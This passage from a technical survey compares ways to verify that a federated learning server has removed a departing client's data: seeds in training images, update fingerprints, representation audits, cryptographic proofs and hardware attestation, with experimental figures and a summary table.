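The distance from the *original* model is slightly more useful. If it is zero, the server has not changed the model. A large distance is weak evidence of removal, because ordinary further training also changes the weights.

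VERIFUL also proposes comparing the two models' output probabilities, which avoids the problem of interchangeable units, but it suggests using the remaining clients' data. The original and retrained models both trained on that data and should largely agree on it, so the comparison could miss differences that appear only on the departing client's records. An auditor would need to include those records too.

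### Seeds inside genuine examples

Like Wei and colleagues, Wang and colleagues object that a model can forget triggered examples much faster than genuine ones. When they applied an approximate unlearning method to a digit classifier, its accuracy on the backdoored images collapsed quickly, while its accuracy on the genuine images due for erasure fell more slowly. Accuracy on unseen test images also fell, so general damage to the model probably caused part of the decline on the genuine images.

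Their alternative, SMS, puts a mark called a seed into the genuine examples themselves. If $x$ is an image and $s$ is the seed, for example a small picture of a digit with some noise, the user submits

$$x_s = (1 - v) \otimes x + v \otimes s$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $v$ sets how visible the seed is at each pixel, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (opaque). The image keeps its correct label.

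An ordinary classifier is unlikely to learn such a seed, because the label does not depend on it. The server therefore trains one branch of the network to classify the image and, at the same time, another to reconstruct it, seed included. The two branches share most of the network. The user separately trains a small classifier to recognise the seed in a reconstructed image. If it detects the seed before removal but not afterwards, the user concludes that the example's influence has been removed.

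In the main experiments, 0.6% of the training images carried seeds. On CIFAR-10, the user's classifier found the seed in 97.67% of cases before removal and in none after retraining. On the celebrity photographs, the rate fell from 95.38% to 2.05%. The drop is far clearer than with membership inference, and accuracy on the main task did not fall.

In the same experiments, a backdoor test still gave a success rate of 100% on CIFAR-10 after retraining. This was the correct result, because the user had asked the server to erase only some genuine images, and the backdoored images stayed in the training data. The comparison shows that a backdoor cannot verify the removal of other examples, but it does not show that backdoors fail when a whole client leaves.

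SMS has drawbacks of its own. On CIFAR-10, training took 43% longer than without any verification. Making the seed fainter to hide it from the server also makes the test less reliable. At $v = 0.2$, where the digit is almost invisible, the user's classifier found only 65.67% of the seeds.

It is also uncertain whether a network that has forgotten the seed has forgotten the example. Wang and colleagues argue that it has, because the shared part of the network must store far more information to redraw an image than to classify it. A CIFAR-10 label carries at most 3.3 bits, while a photograph carries thousands. This shows that redrawing is more demanding, but not that the seed is the last thing to disappear. A network could lose the ability to redraw a small digit in the corner and still recognise the photograph around it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest server might target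 only the seed.

They trained their models centrally, on images that users uploaded. In a federation, all the clients would have to train the redrawing branch, and one client's seed would have to survive averaging. But clients never upload their images, so the server would have less chance to discover the seed.

### Fingerprints in updates

A client can also mark its updates instead of its data. In Goswami's PrivEraserVerify, each client adds a faint perturbation, or fingerprint, to its updates during training. After the removal, the client queries the model with marked data, calculates how much influence the fingerprint still has, and accepts the removal if the result is below a threshold $\delta$. Other clients can also run the check, which doesn't require a working backdoor in the global model.

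Like a trigger, a fingerprint is added to the client's normal contribution and may fade at a different speed from the rest. Averaging also dilutes it. Goswami's tests used 100 clients with ten in each round, so a fingerprint entered the global model at about a tenth of its original strength.

In the same system, the server unlearns a departing client by rebuilding the model from stored updates, leaving out that client's and adding random noise to the rest. The noise alone could push a weak fingerprint below the threshold. The other clients' stored updates can also carry some of the departing client's indirect influence without a recognisable fingerprint.

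### Changes in internal representations

Zhou and colleagues showed that a provider can satisfy tests based only on a model's answers without removing anything from its internal representations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each input. Their own method, Representation Unlearning Verification (RUV), compares these representations before and after removal. An auditor runs the same examples through both models and measures four kinds of change:

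- whether different units respond most strongly to the example;
- how far the representation has turned, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new lists of numbers;
- whether the example still has the same nearest neighbours among a set of reference examples;
- whether it still lies close to reference examples with the same label.

Any update can shift a network's representations, so the auditor also measures the change on similar examples that should stay in the model:

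$$\text{gap} = \text{average change on erased examples} - \text{average change on retained examples}$$

The auditor repeatedly shuffles which examples count as erased and recomputes the gap each time to see how large it could be by chance. RUV accepts the removal if the second-largest of the four standardised gaps exceeds what shuffling would normally produce, so acceptance requires evidence from at least two kinds of change.

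Across three image datasets and six unlearning methods, RUV accepted 98.9% of genuine removals of a whole class and 94.9% of genuine removals of scattered examples. It rejected more than 99% of attempts to pass by changing only the answers. It also usually rejected a model that had only been trained further, with correct labels, on the examples that were supposed to be removed, so a change confined to those examples was not enough to pass.

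These scores measure whether RUV detects that an unlearning method ran. Zhou and colleagues counted acceptance as correct for approximate methods too, without requiring that no influence remained. They also tested partial removal, by retraining models on CIFAR-10 after excluding only some of the images in the request. For scattered examples, the results were:

| Share of the requested images actually excluded | Share of audits that accepted the removal |
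|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 3.7% |
| 75% | 64.7% |
| 100% | 96.1% |

A server that did nothing would almost certainly fail, but one that kept a quarter of the images would pass about two-thirds of the time.

Zhou and colleagues tested RUV on the removal of classes and individual examples, so nobody has yet shown that it works for a departing client. The individual examples made up a tenth of the data and included every class, which resembles the data of one client among ten similar ones. A client receives the global model, so it could compute the representations itself, but it would need retained examples for comparison, and those belong to the other clients. The audit would therefore require a remaining client's help. It would also require assurance that the model being examined is the one in use.

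### Proof that the server followed a procedure

VERIFUL separates the goal of *completeness*, which means that the client's influence is gone, from that of *correctness*, which means that the server carried out the agreed procedure. Tests of the model tend not to distinguish between them. Queries to the model provide evidence of completeness, while cryptography provides evidence of correctness.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks*, designed such a check for federations of vehicles, cameras and phones that connect to servers on drones. These devices come and go, and may not keep their data long enough to test the model with it later. The check instead uses a linear homomorphic hash, a short code for a list of numbers $m$:

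$$h(m) = \prod_i g_i^{\,m_i}$$

The $g_i$ are public values from a mathematical group in which reversing the calculation is impractical. Multiplying two hashes gives the hash of the sum, so $h(a)\,h(b) = h(a+b)$. Suppose one client's update is 5 and the others add up to 3, so the total has the hash $h(8)$. If the server reports that it has subtracted the 5, the client can check that the new total has the hash $h(8)/h(5) = h(3)$. The real protocol does this for whole lists of weights.

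During training, each client also commits to its hashes, so nobody can alter them before the client reveals them. The clients encrypt their updates in a form that lets the server add and subtract them without reading them. When a client leaves, it reveals its hashes and verifies the subtraction. This can catch a server that only pretends to subtract an update, or subtracts only part of it, even if the client never planted a marker.

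A zero-knowledge proof can show a client that a computation followed the agreed rules without revealing the private data involved. In hardware attestation, a protected area of a processor signs a report that it has loaded the expected code. This takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but the report does not guarantee that the code ran to the end without interference, and the protected memory is often too small for a large model. A shared ledger, such as a blockchain run by the consortium, can keep a hard-to-alter record of requests and model versions, but it does not prove that the recorded computations were correct.

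None of these techniques can make a weak unlearning method more effective. For example, a server could prove that it had correctly run one of the subtraction methods that barely weakened the trigger in the VeriFi experiments. Even subtracting all of a client's updates leaves the indirect influence that the client had on the model through other clients' later updates.

A proof is most useful when the procedure itself guarantees removal, as retraining from fresh weights does. The proof would then have to cover the remaining clients' training as well as the server's averaging. Nguyen and colleagues warn that cryptographic proofs become impractical for very large models. For approximate methods, VERIFUL combines proofs with tests of the new model. In its example, a hospital withdraws patient records, and the consortium checks both the evidence of what the server and clients computed and the new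 model's behaviour.

### Which evidence answers which question

The access column assumes that the auditor can query the model.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Further access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor success rate | Has the model stopped giving the target label to triggered inputs? | A trigger planted before removal; a base rate |
| Membership inference | Are the client's real examples still recognisable as training data? | The client's data, comparable unused data and the model's confidence scores |
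| Accuracy by memorisation group | Does the model still recognise the examples that only this client could have taught it? | The client's data and several retrained models |
| Correctly labelled marker | Has the model forgotten an unusual but harmless pattern? | Marked training data; a model that performs badly on the marker |
| Weight distance | Did the weights change at all? | The weights before and after removal |
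| Seed | Can the model still redraw a mark inside the client's real examples? | Seeded training data and an extra training task |
| Fingerprint | Is a mark in the client's updates still detectable? | Control over the client's updates during training |
| Internal representations | Did the model change more on the erased examples than on similar retained ones? | Both models' internal activity, the erased examples and retained examples |
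| Cryptographic proof | Was the stated procedure followed? | Commitments or proofs created during training and removal |
| Hardware attestation | Did the server load the intended code? | A trusted processor and its signed report |
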